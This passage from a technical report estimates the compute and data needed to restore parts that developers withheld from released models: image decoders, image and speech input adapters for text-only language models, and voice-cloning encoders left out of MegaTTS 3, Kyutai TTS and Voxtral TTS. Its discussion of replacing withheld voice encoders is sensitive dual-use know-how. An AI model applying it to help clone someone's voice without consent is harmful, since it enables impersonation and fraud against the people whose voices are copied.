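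expected pixel error ≈ Tr(G × C)

where G describes the decoder's sensitivity in each direction and C the generator's typical errors. A decoder trained only on clean vectors has no reason to be tolerant in directions it never met.

To test this, they decoded the same 50,000 sets of vectors from a finished 23-layer generator twice, once with the ordinary decoder and once with a decoder trained on averages of random subsets of layers. Generation FID without guidance was 3.01 with the ordinary decoder and 2.21 with the new one. Since the generator was unchanged, the ordinary decoder had evidently been making the results worse.

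With guidance, however, both decoders scored 1.25. Du and colleagues improved on this with a different method, retraining the generator to work on the output of the decoder's first layer, where the sensitive directions already have more weight. That lowered the guided score to 1.07 for 23 layers and 0.984 for seven. The 23-layer version still scores worse, so the older explanation may also be partly right.

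The gap between FIDs of 1.06 and 0.984 needs caution because it is smaller than the effect of how categories are sampled. Zheng and colleagues found that generating the same number of pictures for every ImageNet category, instead of drawing categories at random, improves FID by about 0.1. The decoder swap is the useful finding for a restorer, because it can repair disappointing output without another generator run.

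### Measured budgets for decoders and generators

The most detailed accounts come from Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *AlignTok*, a project at the University of Washington and Adobe. They also start from DINOv2 but compress its 1,024 numbers per patch (they use a larger version) to 32, which suits ordinary diffusion models. The work has three stages, with these costs on ImageNet:

1. The encoder stays frozen while a small adapter and a decoder of about 42 million parameters train, for 107 A100 GPU-hours.
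2. All the parts train together, for 377 GPU-hours. An extra loss keeps the compressed vectors close to those of the first stage, so that the encoder picks up detail without forgetting what pictures mean.
3. Only the decoder trains, for 92 GPU-hours.

The total is 576 A100 GPU-hours, or somewhat under $600 at the lease price used earlier. Reconstruction FID was 1.63 after the first stage, 0.36 after the second and 0.26 after the third. Two-thirds of the money went to changing the encoder. Anyone who needs the encoder exactly as released, perhaps because another model depends on its vectors, can't take that step. Zheng and colleagues avoided it by keeping all 768 numbers per patch, which requires a more demanding generator. At the first-stage rate per picture, their 16 epochs of decoder training would take roughly 290 A100 GPU-hours.

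A released encoder saves surprisingly little compute at this stage. Chen and colleagues estimate that training an ordinary autoencoder, with no pretrained encoder, takes about 800 A100 GPU-hours. The benefit comes later, in the generator's results. After equal training and without guidance, a generator scored 4.05 on their vectors and 10.17 on the ordinary autoencoder's (lower is better).

They trained most of their models on H100s, so the parts can be compared by their H100 training times. The prices below use the $2.74 per GPU-hour quoted earlier.

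| Part | Training pictures | H100 GPU-hours | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted encoder and decoder | ImageNet | 296 | $810 |
| Generator for ImageNet categories, 673 million parameters | ImageNet, 64 epochs | 96 | $260 |
| Adapted encoder and decoder for general pictures | LAION | 1,760 | $4,800 |
| Text-to-image generator, 2 billion parameters | LAION | 8,800 | $24,000 |

Training the decoder takes more compute than training the generator when the images come from a thousand fixed categories. Most people would want to restore generation from free text, and there the generator takes five times as much compute as the encoder and decoder together. The whole text-to-image project took 10,560 H100 GPU-hours, more than 2,600 times the 4 A100 GPU-hours of the Anole repair, and the H100 is the faster chip.

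Newer training methods reduce the generator's share. Singh and colleagues needed 80 epochs where Zheng and colleagues had used 800, partly because they also trained the generator's inner layers to predict the encoder's vectors. Their run took about 10.5 hours instead of more than a week. At the rate in the table, adjusted for model size, training would fall from around 1,500 H100 GPU-hours to 150. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) merges neighbouring patches into one vector. With two-by-two blocks, the generator processes a quarter as many vectors.

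Data can be a tighter limit than compute. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained decoders for a frozen SigLIP 2 on up to 73 million pictures instead of ImageNet's 1.28 million. This hardly helped on ImageNet itself, where reconstruction FID fell from 0.462 to 0.435. On pictures of written text, FID was 2.640 with ImageNet alone and 2.406 with 64 million web and synthetic pictures, but fell to 1.621 once the team added 9 million pictures of rendered text. The encoder had already retained enough information about the letters, but the decoder needed suitable examples to learn to draw them. Anyone rebuilding a decoder for one kind of picture should expect to need data of that kind.

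### Adding image output to a language model

A text-only language model's outputs can guide a separate image generator. MetaQueries (Pan et al., 2025) adds trainable vectors called queries to the prompt. The frozen language model processes them along with the words, and a connector converts the results into inputs that guide a diffusion model. The connector works like a projector, except that it maps out of the language model instead of into it. Pan and colleagues trained on about 25 million image-caption pairs and started from an image generator that was already public. Freezing the language model saves only about a third of its training compute, because training the queries, like training a projector, still requires passing gradients back through the language model.

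LMFusion, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, freezes Llama 3's text weights and adds a parallel set of weights for images in every layer. They reported that it used half the compute of a comparable model trained from scratch on both text and images, and generated slightly better images. The saving is useful but far smaller than in the Chameleon repair, because the new weights have to learn everything about images.

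Tong and colleagues tested the MetaQueries design more recently. They used 256 queries, a two-layer connector, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters and a new diffusion model of 2.4 billion that generates SigLIP 2 vectors. In their main runs they trained the language model too. After 30,000 steps of 2,048 pictures each, the model scored 0.495 on GenEval, the benchmark on which the original Chameleon scored 0.39. By the compute formula, the image part of this run needs about 250 H100 GPU-hours at 40 per cent of the rated speed. At the much lower efficiency of the text-to-image generator in the table, it would need about 1,300. The cost is therefore between $700 and $3,600, and freezing the language model would cut the lower figure by only about 13 per cent.

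Some of the earlier fixes mattered less at this size. The extra-wide module added 0.11 to the GenEval score of a diffusion model with 500 million parameters but little at 2.4 billion, where the network is already wide enough without it. The noise schedule shift remained essential, and without it the score was 0.236 instead of 0.496.

A short final round of training on selected pictures made a larger difference than any of these design choices. Singh and colleagues attached a generator of about 900 million parameters to a language model of 600 million. It scored 0.624 on GenEval with the released encoder, against 0.417 with the vectors of FLUX, a widely used commercial-grade autoencoder. After fine-tuning on 60,000 high-quality pictures, the scores were 0.827 and 0.783, so the released encoder's advantage shrank from 0.21 to 0.04. A restorer with good data can evidently manage with a worse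 starting point, though harder prompts than GenEval's might show a wider gap.

Good training data often comes from another image generator. Tong and colleagues produced 24.7 million of their training pictures with FLUX.1-schnell, an openly released model. Training on these alone gave a GenEval score of 0.451, compared with 0.259 for 39.3 million pictures from the web. Anyone who can do this already has an image generator, as does anyone who copies MetaQueries. For plain text-to-image output, attaching that generator to a language model adds cost and perhaps no new capability.

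The language model is worth including only if it helps by understanding harder requests or by judging the results, and the evidence for the first is modest so far. When Tong and colleagues replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter language model with one of 7 billion, GenEval rose only from 0.532 to 0.555. Judging helped more. The generator produces the same kind of vectors that the language model receives for image input, so the model can assess a picture before the decoder draws it. When the smaller language model picked the best 4 of every 32 candidates, the score rose to 0.643. This took no further training, but the system had to generate eight candidates for every picture kept.

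## Adding image and speech input to text-only language models

Image input is easier to add to a language model than image output. The model already outputs text, so it needs no decoder or image generator, and anyone can download a good image encoder. The remaining work is to connect the encoder to the model and train the model to use the encoder's output. Since 2023, outsiders have done this, in some cases with a few hundred GPU-hours or less.

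### The LLaVA recipe

The usual method comes from LLaVA, an open research project that began in 2023. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, described LLaVA-1.5, the version that much later work copies. (This is a different Liu from the one behind Lumina-mGPT.) They joined a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. The encoder takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna expects vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a two-layer projector converts them. Zhan and Derr (2025), in *Inverse-LLaVA*, give its parameter count:

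1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 = 20,979,712

That is 0.3 per cent of the backbone. Training then has two stages:

1. In the caption stage, the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The projected image vectors go into the language model, which predicts the caption, and training adjusts only the projector. This uses 558,000 image-caption pairs.
2. In the instruction stage, the encoder stays frozen while the projector and the whole language model train on 665,000 examples, mostly questions and requests about pictures, with answers.

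According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), the first LLaVA used 150,000 synthetic instruction examples, which a text-only GPT-4 wrote from image captions and object coordinates. LLaVA-1.5 added public datasets of questions about images.

Liu and colleagues report that training on eight A100s took about 6 hours for the caption stage and 20 for the instruction stage, apparently for the 13-billion-parameter version. That is 208 GPU-hours, or about $200 at the A100 lease price used earlier.

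The rule for a new part in front of a frozen backbone gives a plausible estimate of about 21 A100 GPU-hours for the caption stage of the smaller version. At roughly 600 tokens per pair, the stage processes 335 million tokens and needs 4 × 7 billion × 335 million operations, which the estimate assumes run at 40 per cent of the chip's rated speed. A later team measured under four hours on eight chips, or less than 32 GPU-hours.

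The projector's design mattered less than the training examples. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions with a maximum perception score of 2,000, the original LLaVA scored 810. Adding one public question collection raised the score to 1,197. Adding a request for a single word or phrase to the prompts then raised it to 1,324. Replacing the one-layer projector with a two-layer one raised it only to 1,355.

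The recipe also needed little paired data by 2023 standards. Alibaba's Qwen-VL trained on 1.4 billion image-text pairs, 2,500 times as many as LLaVA-1.5, and scored 78.8 on a general question-answering test, where LLaVA-1.5 scored 78.5. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, Qwen-VL scored 63.8 and LLaVA-1.5 scored 58.2, though Qwen-VL also received larger images.

Three years later, LLaVA-1.5 is mainly useful as a model to experiment on. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026), for example, used it because outsiders can reproduce its whole training process from public data.

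### What the caption stage teaches

In October 2026, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, published *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, a study of what the projector learns. They trained projectors on different fractions of the 558,000 captions, then put every model through the same instruction stage and tested it on 16 benchmarks. They used a language model of only 1.4 billion parameters to keep the experiment affordable.

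| Share of captions used | Average of 16 benchmarks | MMBench (general questions) | DocVQA (scanned documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.9 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 37.1 | 39.3 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 37.7 | 39.0 | 14.2 |
| 50% | 38.6 | 42.2 | 15.4 |
| 100% | 38.2 | 39.9 | 15.7 |

With 10 per cent of the captions, the model reached 97 per cent of the full score, but a model that skipped the caption stage already reached 81 per cent. The first tenth of the captions therefore brought about 85 per cent of the improvement from the caption stage, and the first fifth brought about 93 per cent. A tenth of the captions brought nearly all of the gain on MMBench but only about 60 per cent of the gain on DocVQA, which tests reading.

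The team also took two projectors trained on different caption collections and averaged their weights in different proportions. Every mixture did better overall than either original, and the even mixture did best, although averaging two neural networks usually produces one that works badly. It worked here only because both projectors had started from the same random weights. When the team trained two projectors on the same captions from different starting weights, each scored about 80 on a captioning measure, but their average scored 0.7.

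Many different projectors will work, so someone rebuilding a model doesn't have to recover the developer's own. If a developer published an encoder and a language model and withheld only the projector, replacing it would cost very little.

### A projector computed without training

Gröger and colleagues then dropped the caption stage and calculated a projector directly. Their method, PORTAL, makes the image vectors resemble the language model's word vectors statistically. It needs no captions, only about 1,024 pictures and the vectors that the language model already stores for its vocabulary. The projector's first layer is

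W₁ = V_t × diag(σ_t / σ_s) × V_sᵀ

b₁ = μ_t − W₁ × μ_s

and an image vector x becomes W₁x + b₁. The letter s marks the source, the image vectors, and t the target, the word vectors.

- μ_s and μ_t are the averages of the two sets of vectors.
- V_s holds the 512 directions in which the image vectors vary most, in order of size. V_t holds the same for the word vectors.
- σ_s and σ_t are the standard deviations along those directions.
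- diag(σ_t / σ_s) is a table with the 512 ratios of these deviations on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Reading the first line from right to left gives the order of the steps. V_sᵀ measures how far the image vector extends in each of its 512 main directions. The ratios stretch or shrink those distances to match the spread of the word vectors, and V_t rebuilds a vector of the language model's length from them. The second line moves the average image vector onto the average word vector. The projector's usual second layer starts out as the identity, which passes its input through unchanged. (The nonlinear function between the layers still applies.)

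The formula pairs the strongest image direction with the strongest word direction, the second with the second, and so on. It doesn't use any information about which picture goes with which word, so nothing in it ensures that a patch of dog fur is mapped near the word "dog".

The team's explanation for why this works begins with normalisation. The language models they used rescale vectors to a standard length before comparing them, so what matters is how their directions are spread. For vectors of equal length with an average of zero, the standard deviation ω of the cosine between two random vectors follows from their covariance Σ:

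ω² = (Tr Σ²) / (Tr Σ)²

The inverse of ω² is roughly the number of directions that the vectors use. In three pairs of models, ω was 0.23 for the raw image vectors, or about 19 directions, and 0.05 to 0.06 for the word vectors, or about 280 to 400 directions. PORTAL lowered ω for the image vectors to between 0.09 and 0.10, or 100 to 120 directions, while a random projector left it at 0.23. These counts are approximate because real vectors differ in length, but the image vectors clearly still used fewer directions than the word vectors after PORTAL.

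Calculating the projector takes under 30 seconds on one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. The team compared the calculated projector with a trained one and a random one, using the same instruction stage for all three. The scores are averages over the 16 benchmarks.

| Language model and encoder | Random projector | Trained on 558,000 captions | PORTAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, CLIP | 44.9 | 48.0 | 47.4 |
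| Vicuna 1.5 7B, SigLIP | 40.5 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLIP | 50.4 | 50.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CLIP | 41.5 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CLIP | 48.6 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CLIP | 37.7 | 37.6 | 39.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B, CLIP | 40.5 | 43.8 | 42.2 |

PORTAL beat the trained projector in three of the seven pairs, but in those three the trained projector was hardly better than a random one. The team had copied LLaVA's training settings, which Liu and colleagues chose for Vicuna, so the caption stage may have worked poorly with other language models. I read the table as evidence that PORTAL is about as good as a well-run caption stage, not better.

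Small differences are also weak evidence, because each result comes from a single training run. The paper reports the Llama 3.1 8B comparison twice, and the averages for the same set-up differ by up to one point.

PORTAL clearly fell short with Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 1B, mainly on reading text and charts. Qwen's DocVQA score, for example, fell from 23.0 to 18.9. The team suggests this is probably because averages and spreads don't capture how letters are arranged on a page, whereas captions do. Several other pairs, however, scored slightly higher on reading with PORTAL.

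The calculated projector can be refined with a small number of captions. With Vicuna and CLIP, about 4,000 captions were enough to match the projector trained on 558,000, and the refinement took roughly 1/135 of the computation.

### The instruction stage remains

Every model scored in the PORTAL table had been through the instruction stage. On eight A100s, that stage took 2.4 hours for Qwen 2.5 0.5B (19 GPU-hours), 5.4 hours for Llama 3.1 8B (43 GPU-hours) and 10 hours for Qwen 2.5 7B (80 GPU-hours). Each run would cost about $20 to $80. PORTAL saves the caption stage, which is less than half of the total for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

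It may also shift some of the learning from projector training to instruction training. A projector trained on captions already gives the language model meaningful input, and Liu and colleagues show such a model correctly naming the colour of a man's shirt before any instruction training. With PORTAL, the language model probably has to learn during instruction training what the image vectors mean.

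The instruction stage could take less compute. Liu and colleagues randomly removed up to 75 per cent of LLaVA's training mixture without a significant loss in performance. If the same holds for Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction stage would take about 11 GPU-hours. Neither team tested this reduction together with PORTAL.

Zhan and Derr removed the caption stage in another way and measured the whole training run. Their model, Inverse-LLaVA, keeps the image vectors at their original length and converts the text to match them inside the language model's first attention layer. Attention is the step in which each position in the input draws information from the others. The encoder and language model stay frozen, while training updates about 38 million new parameters at that layer and a set of LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that add a correction to a frozen layer.

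One pass over the 665,000 instructions took 39.49 GPU-hours on two H100s, or about $108 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The H100 is rated about three times as fast as the A100, so this run may not have used less computation than the two-stage recipe. Memory use peaked at about 60 gigabytes per GPU, more than any gaming card has.

Inverse-LLaVA scored 78.5 on VQAv2, a general question-answering test, against 79.1 for a LLaVA-1.5 model with the same kind of adapters. The gap was wider on TextVQA (57.0 against 58.5) and MMBench (62.6 against 67.1). When Zhan and Derr added captioned pictures to the training, the model got better at recognising celebrities but began to answer questions in the wrong format. Mixing instructions back into the training corrected the format.

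A restored model can also lose abilities that nobody thought to test. In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-style models questions in fourteen languages, once with a picture and once with a description of it. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 replied in the questioner's language 6 to 14 percentage points less often with the picture than with the description, and a smaller model did so 43 to 53 points less often.

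Translating the training data to fix the problem made it worse in both languages tested, Chinese and German. Starting from a language model that was already good at the language helped. The researchers traced the problem to the language model, and correcting its middle layers reduced the problem without retraining.

### Llama 3 before Meta added images

Llama 3 is a useful example because Meta described the parts it withheld. Meta released the first text-only Llama 3 models in April 2024. Its July paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also described experimental versions that took images, video and speech as input. Meta did not release those versions because it said they were "still under development".

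For images, Meta trained its own encoder and inserted new attention layers that feed the encoder's output into the language model. For speech, it trained another encoder and an adapter that converts sound into vectors the language model can take in directly. Meta kept the language model frozen in both cases, so outsiders could build on the same base by using the released text models.

Outside developers had already added image input to Llama 3 about five months before Meta did. XTuner, an open-source training toolkit, published a LLaVA version of Llama 3 8B in April 2024, the month Meta released the language model. In May, the LLaVA developers published a stronger version using their newer recipe, LLaVA-NeXT. Meta released its own image models on September 25 as part of Llama 3.2.

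The table compares several ways of giving a Llama 3 model image input. The first two rows come from Gröger and colleagues, and the rest come from the developers. Their test conditions differ, so only large gaps are meaningful.

| Model | MMMU (university-level questions) | ChartQA (charts) | DocVQA (scanned documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LLaVA-1.5 recipe | 36.8 | 15.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PORTAL | 38.6 | 16.8 | 22.7 |
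| Llama 3 8B, LLaVA-NeXT | 41.7 | 69.5 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.7 | 83.4 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 60.3 | 85.5 | 90.1 |

The basic recipe produces a model that can hardly read documents, largely because of the encoder's resolution. A page with 60 lines of text, shrunk to 336 pixels high, has fewer than six pixels per line, and the projector cannot recover the lost detail. LLaVA-NeXT cuts large pictures into pieces, encodes each separately, and adds documents and charts to the instruction data. It closed most of the gap with Meta's model on DocVQA while still using fewer than a million instruction examples.

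Meta spent far more. Its model card for Llama 3.2 lists about 6 billion image-text pairs and, for the 11-billion-parameter model, roughly 246,000 H100 GPU-hours of image training. Those GPU-hours would cost about $670,000 at $2.74 an hour, and are about a sixth of the 1.46 million that Meta reports for training the text model Llama 3.1 8B. The 11-billion-parameter model scored about 10 points higher than LLaVA-NeXT on documents, 14 points higher on charts and 9 points higher on university-level questions.

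Withholding image input from Llama 3 delayed a good version by a few months and a basic one by perhaps a few days. Meta said the work was unfinished, so this was hardly a failed safety measure. But a developer that withheld image input for safety reasons would gain the same short delays.

### Speech in and speech out

Speech input follows the same pattern, with a speech encoder in place of the image encoder. Spoken answers also require a way to turn the language model's text into sound. A simple solution is a separate speech synthesiser, which needs no training but makes the user wait for the text.

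Fang, Guo and colleagues, in *LLaMA-Omni*, built a faster system on Llama 3.1 8B in September 2024, less than two months after Meta published the language model. They used the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's openly released speech-recognition model. They first trained an adapter and the language model to answer spoken instructions in text. They then froze those parts and trained a small decoder to turn the language model's internal states into units of sound, which a ready-made network converts into audio. The decoder can start before the written answer is complete, so the first sound comes after as little as 226 milliseconds.

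Training took less than three days on four L40s, a cheaper data-centre chip than the H100. That is under 288 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $800 even at the H100 price. The 200,000 spoken instructions and answers came from speech synthesisers, so the team didn't need to record anyone.

*Stream-Omni* (2025) extends the approach by adding both image and speech input to Llama 3.1 8B, along with speech output, using eight H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Its image encoder, speech tokenizer and final speech decoder come from public releases. The new speech parts are three layers below the language model and five above it, each the same size as one of Llama's own layers. Based on Llama's published dimensions, these eight layers have about 1.7 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as LLaVA's projector.

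LLaMA-Omni 2, the successor to LLaMA-Omni, came out in May 2025 in several sizes. *Towards Efficient Speech-Text Jointly Decoding within One Speech Language Model* (2025) used three of these models as its main baselines, partly because their fine-tuning used far less speech data than that of most competing models.

To imitate a particular person from a short recording, these systems would need another kind of encoder, which some speech developers withhold.

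### How far cheap adapters fall short

Models built with the cheap recipe score far below models trained on large amounts of visual data. Qwen 2.5 allows a fairly direct comparison, because Alibaba built its own image-reading model, Qwen2.5-VL, from the same family of language models. The left column shows the 2026 measurements by Gröger and colleagues with a trained projector, and the right column shows Alibaba's published scores from 2025. Again, the test conditions are not identical.

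| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 recipe | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 56.6 | 68.5 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 44.7 | 58.6 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 66.9 | 83.9 |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 57.2 | 84.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 19.0 | 87.3 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 23.0 | 95.7 |

The difference is 12 points on everyday scenes and more than 70 on documents, so the loss from using the cheaper basic recipe depends heavily on the model's purpose. Sorting holiday photographs needs little more than that recipe, while extracting numbers from scanned invoices needs higher resolution and suitable training data.

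Qwen2.5-VL also began as a text model, so the gap doesn't show that image input has to be part of training from the start. Alibaba added an encoder that accepts pictures at varying resolutions and, according to Zhan and Derr, a training corpus of 4.1 trillion tokens. By the compute formula, fully training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of those tokens would take about 137,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $375,000. That is the same order of magnitude as Meta's spending on Llama 3.2 11B and several thousand times the cost of the instruction stage alone.

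Meta switched to training on text and images together from the start with Llama 4, in April 2025. Scout, the smaller of the two models it released then, scored 94.4 on DocVQA and 69.4 on MMMU. Llama 3.2 90B, which used an expensive adapter on a frozen text model, had scored 90.1 and 60.3, so it came within about four points on documents. The larger gap on MMMU is harder to attribute to joint training, since the questions also test knowledge and reasoning, and Llama 4 was a newer language model.

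## Replacing encoders withheld from speech models

### Why developers hold back the encoder

A text-to-speech model that can imitate voices takes two inputs, the text to read and a set of vectors describing the voice to read it in. An encoder computes those vectors from a recording, and a few seconds of anybody's speech are enough to give the model a new voice. Users who don't have the encoder are limited to voices whose vectors somebody else has already computed. A developer worried about impersonation can therefore withhold the encoder and publish the rest of the model, which will still read aloud at full quality.

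*MegaTTS 3* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that learns to imitate voices. Its encoder compresses each second of sound into 25 vectors, and its decoder turns such vectors back into sound. A diffusion transformer with about 300 million parameters sits between the two. In training, the team kept a random 10 to 90 per cent of a recorded passage's vectors as the voice sample and hid the rest. The transformer had to predict the hidden vectors from the sample and from the phonemes, the speech sounds that make up the text. Because phonemes specify only which sounds to make, the transformer had to take the timbre, accent and rhythm from the sample. It trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and learned to imitate speakers it had never encountered.

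The voice remains a separate input when the model generates speech. At each step the transformer makes three predictions g, one from the text and the voice sample, one from the text alone and one from neither, and combines them:

prediction = g(∅, ∅) + α_text × [g(text, ∅) − g(∅, ∅)] + α_voice × [g(text, voice) − g(text, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ marks an omitted input. The last bracket is the difference that the voice sample makes, and a higher α_voice pulls the result closer to the speaker. Withholding the encoder leaves this mechanism intact, so the ability to imitate a speaker is dormant in the released weights. Image generation was similarly dormant in Chameleon, but here the missing part is at the input.

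The withheld encoder can be a small part of a speech model. Mistral, a French company, lists the sizes of Voxtral TTS's components in *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026). The backbone has 3.4 billion parameters, a second transformer has 390 million, and the audio codec, which encodes and decodes sound, has 300 million. The codec is symmetric, so its encoder should have about 150 million parameters, less than 4 per cent of the total. The accompanying paper, *Voxtral TTS* (2026), gives the codec's output as 2.14 kilobits per second, so the tokens for a ten-second voice sample would fit into 3 kilobytes.

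### Three releases without a voice encoder

ByteDance, Mistral and the Paris research lab Kyutai each published a speech model without the part that processes new voices.

| | MegaTTS 3 | Kyutai TTS | Voxtral TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Voices supplied | A set with ready-made vectors | Hundreds, from public datasets and donors | 20 presets |
| Withheld component | Encoder half of the codec | Separate voice embedding model | Encoder half of the codec |
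| Stated reason | Security | Preventing abuse, ensuring consent | None |
| Developer's route to a new voice | Request queue with a safety check | Public voice donation | Mistral's own platform |

ByteDance's only explanation for the omission in its model card is "for security issues". Researchers who want to evaluate the model on other voices can upload clips of up to 24 seconds. ByteDance promises to check the clips for safety issues, which it does not define, and then publish the vectors. It describes the project as mainly academic, and this process suits academic evaluation better than everyday use. A later copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has the same notice.

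Kyutai gave fuller reasons for withholding voice cloning. Its model can clone a voice from a ten-second sample, and Kyutai (2025) wrote in its release post that it was not releasing this capability directly "to prevent abuse". On the project page, it said it wanted to ensure that people's voices "are only cloned consensually".

In the model card, Kyutai presented the restriction as an alternative to watermarking, which hides a signal in synthetic speech so that software can recognise it later. Users of an open model can easily turn watermarking off, and in Kyutai's early experiments, existing speech systems' watermarks also failed to survive compression. Withholding the encoder makes a fake harder to produce, while a watermark would only help to identify it afterwards.

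People who want to add a voice to Kyutai TTS can donate a recording. Kyutai (2025) requires donors to be adults, use their own voice and leave out anything that identifies them. Kyutai may then publish the recording and its vectors under an open licence such as CC0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose, subject to Kyutai's acceptable-use policy. The lab warns that it can't control all later uses and that the voice might end up speaking words the donor never authorised. Donors can ask for deletion, but Kyutai can delete only its own copies. In its *Privacy Policy* for the project, Kyutai admits that it has limited means of enforcing the acceptable-use policy on an open dataset.

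Mistral's announcement and model card give no safety reason for withholding the encoder. The model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, refers users who want voices other than the presets to the company's AI Studio. Users who supply a recording to the public model get an error message about missing encoder weights, according to *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. SGLang, another such program, also supports only the preset voices, according to its *Voxtral TTS* page.

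The obvious explanation for withholding the encoder is commercial. Mistral charges $0.016 per 1,000 characters for speech through its online service and invites users to record their own voice in its Studio. The public weights also carry a non-commercial licence, though Mistral attributes this to the licences of the recordings behind the preset voices. Safety may have been another, unstated reason, since a company can monitor and block accounts on its own platform but cannot monitor or block copies of its weights. But Mistral still offers voice cloning through its hosted Voxtral model, which it advertises as able to adapt to a three-second sample.

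### Missing costs and quality tests

A third party later published a compatible encoder for MegaTTS 3, though no neutral source gives the date. Nobody appears to have published a reliable account of its training hours or data, or an independent test of its quality. Outsiders were therefore able to replace the withheld encoder, but it is unclear whether this took as few resources as the Chameleon repair or closer to what a new image decoder requires.

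The developers' figures don't establish how much compute replacing the MegaTTS 3 encoder would take. Jiang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together for 2 million steps on eight A100s but didn't report how long this took. The run would have used about 440 A100 GPU-hours at ten steps per second, or about 4,400 at one step per second. Even an exact figure would cover the original development of both parts rather than the replacement of one.

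Kyutai published training figures only for its speech model as a whole, so the voice embedding model's share is unknown. Kyutai trained the full model on 32 H100s for 750,000 steps. Each step used 64 two-minute segments, for a total of 1.6 million hours of audio.

The meaning of "restored" is also unclear without a quality test. Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with a separate network that turns a recording into a vector representing the speaker. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the voice sample and the generated speech, and ranges from −1 to 1. With its original encoder, MegaTTS 3 scored 0.71 on a standard set of audiobook readings. Genuine recordings of the same speakers scored slightly lower, at 0.68, perhaps because the model copies the sound of the sample as well as the voice. A replacement encoder that scored 0.7 on the same readings would restore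 the capability almost fully, while one that scored 0.4 would produce a much looser resemblance. A proper test would also need noisy recordings and a range of accents, because a replacement could do well on clean audiobooks but fail on a voicemail.

Independent tests would be useful even for the original systems. Kyutai reports English similarity scores of 77.1 for its own model, 57.4 for a commercial model from ElevenLabs, and 82.5 for CSM, another speech model, but the comparison used only 15 news articles per language.

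In Mistral's tests, listeners preferred Voxtral to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 58.3 per cent of comparisons with the two companies' standard voices and in 68.4 per cent with cloned voices. The model's advantage in these tests was larger for voice cloning, the function missing from the public weights. Slator's trade-press report *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* cautions that these are company results without independent validation.

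### Developers begin to include voice cloning

In January 2026, six months after withholding its voice embedding model, Kyutai released *Pocket TTS*, a model that clones voices. It has 100 million parameters, about an eighteenth as many as Kyutai TTS. It needs no graphics processor and generates speech about six times faster than real time on a MacBook Air. Users can supply the voice as an ordinary sound file. Harvey (2026) reported in *Meet Pocket TTS* that five seconds of speech were enough for the model to copy a person's tone and accent, as well as the acoustics of the room.

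Kyutai replaced a technical restriction on voice cloning with a contractual one. The release terms prohibit "voice impersonation or cloning without explicit and lawful consent", fraudulent calls, and passing off generated speech as a genuine recording. Users must log in to Hugging Face and accept these terms before downloading the cloning version. The login links the download to an account, but Kyutai can't tell from it whose voice the user will later supply.

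Kyutai also published a version without voice cloning. An undated listing in its *Text-To-Speech* collection on Hugging Face shows about 35,800 downloads for that version and 32,600 for the one with cloning. Many users may not need to clone voices, though some probably just wanted to avoid the form.

The older model's voice embedding network is still unavailable. Kyutai's overview page, *Text-to-speech*, presents both models but doesn't explain why Kyutai treated them differently. The smaller model's size hardly makes it safer, since it runs on more people's computers. Competition is a more plausible explanation, although Kyutai doesn't give that reason on the page.

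In January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS, which clones a voice from three seconds of audio, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The team published the tokenizers as well as the speech models, so users can supply their own recordings from the start. In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, Willison describes recording himself reading his website's biography and having the model read the Qwen announcement in his voice. The larger model is a 4.54-gigabyte download, and he could try it free in a web browser.

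Voice cloning is now common in open speech models. vLLM's *Text-To-Speech (Online Serving)* covers eight of them, and seven can clone a voice from a recording, though OmniVoice can do so only offline, not through vLLM's server. The eighth, Ming-flash-omni-TTS, takes a written description of the voice instead. Only Voxtral's cloning is marked "gated upstream", meaning that the developer has restricted it. Two of the seven, GLM-TTS and MOSS-TTS-Nano, require a voice recording with every request.

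### Who the omission affects

The argument for withholding the encoder is that it deters casual misuse. Somebody who downloads Voxtral to imitate a colleague gets an error message, and many would give up. Finding or training a replacement takes some knowledge and persistence, and people who act on impulse may have neither. ByteDance's queue also adds a human or automated check that a licence cannot provide.

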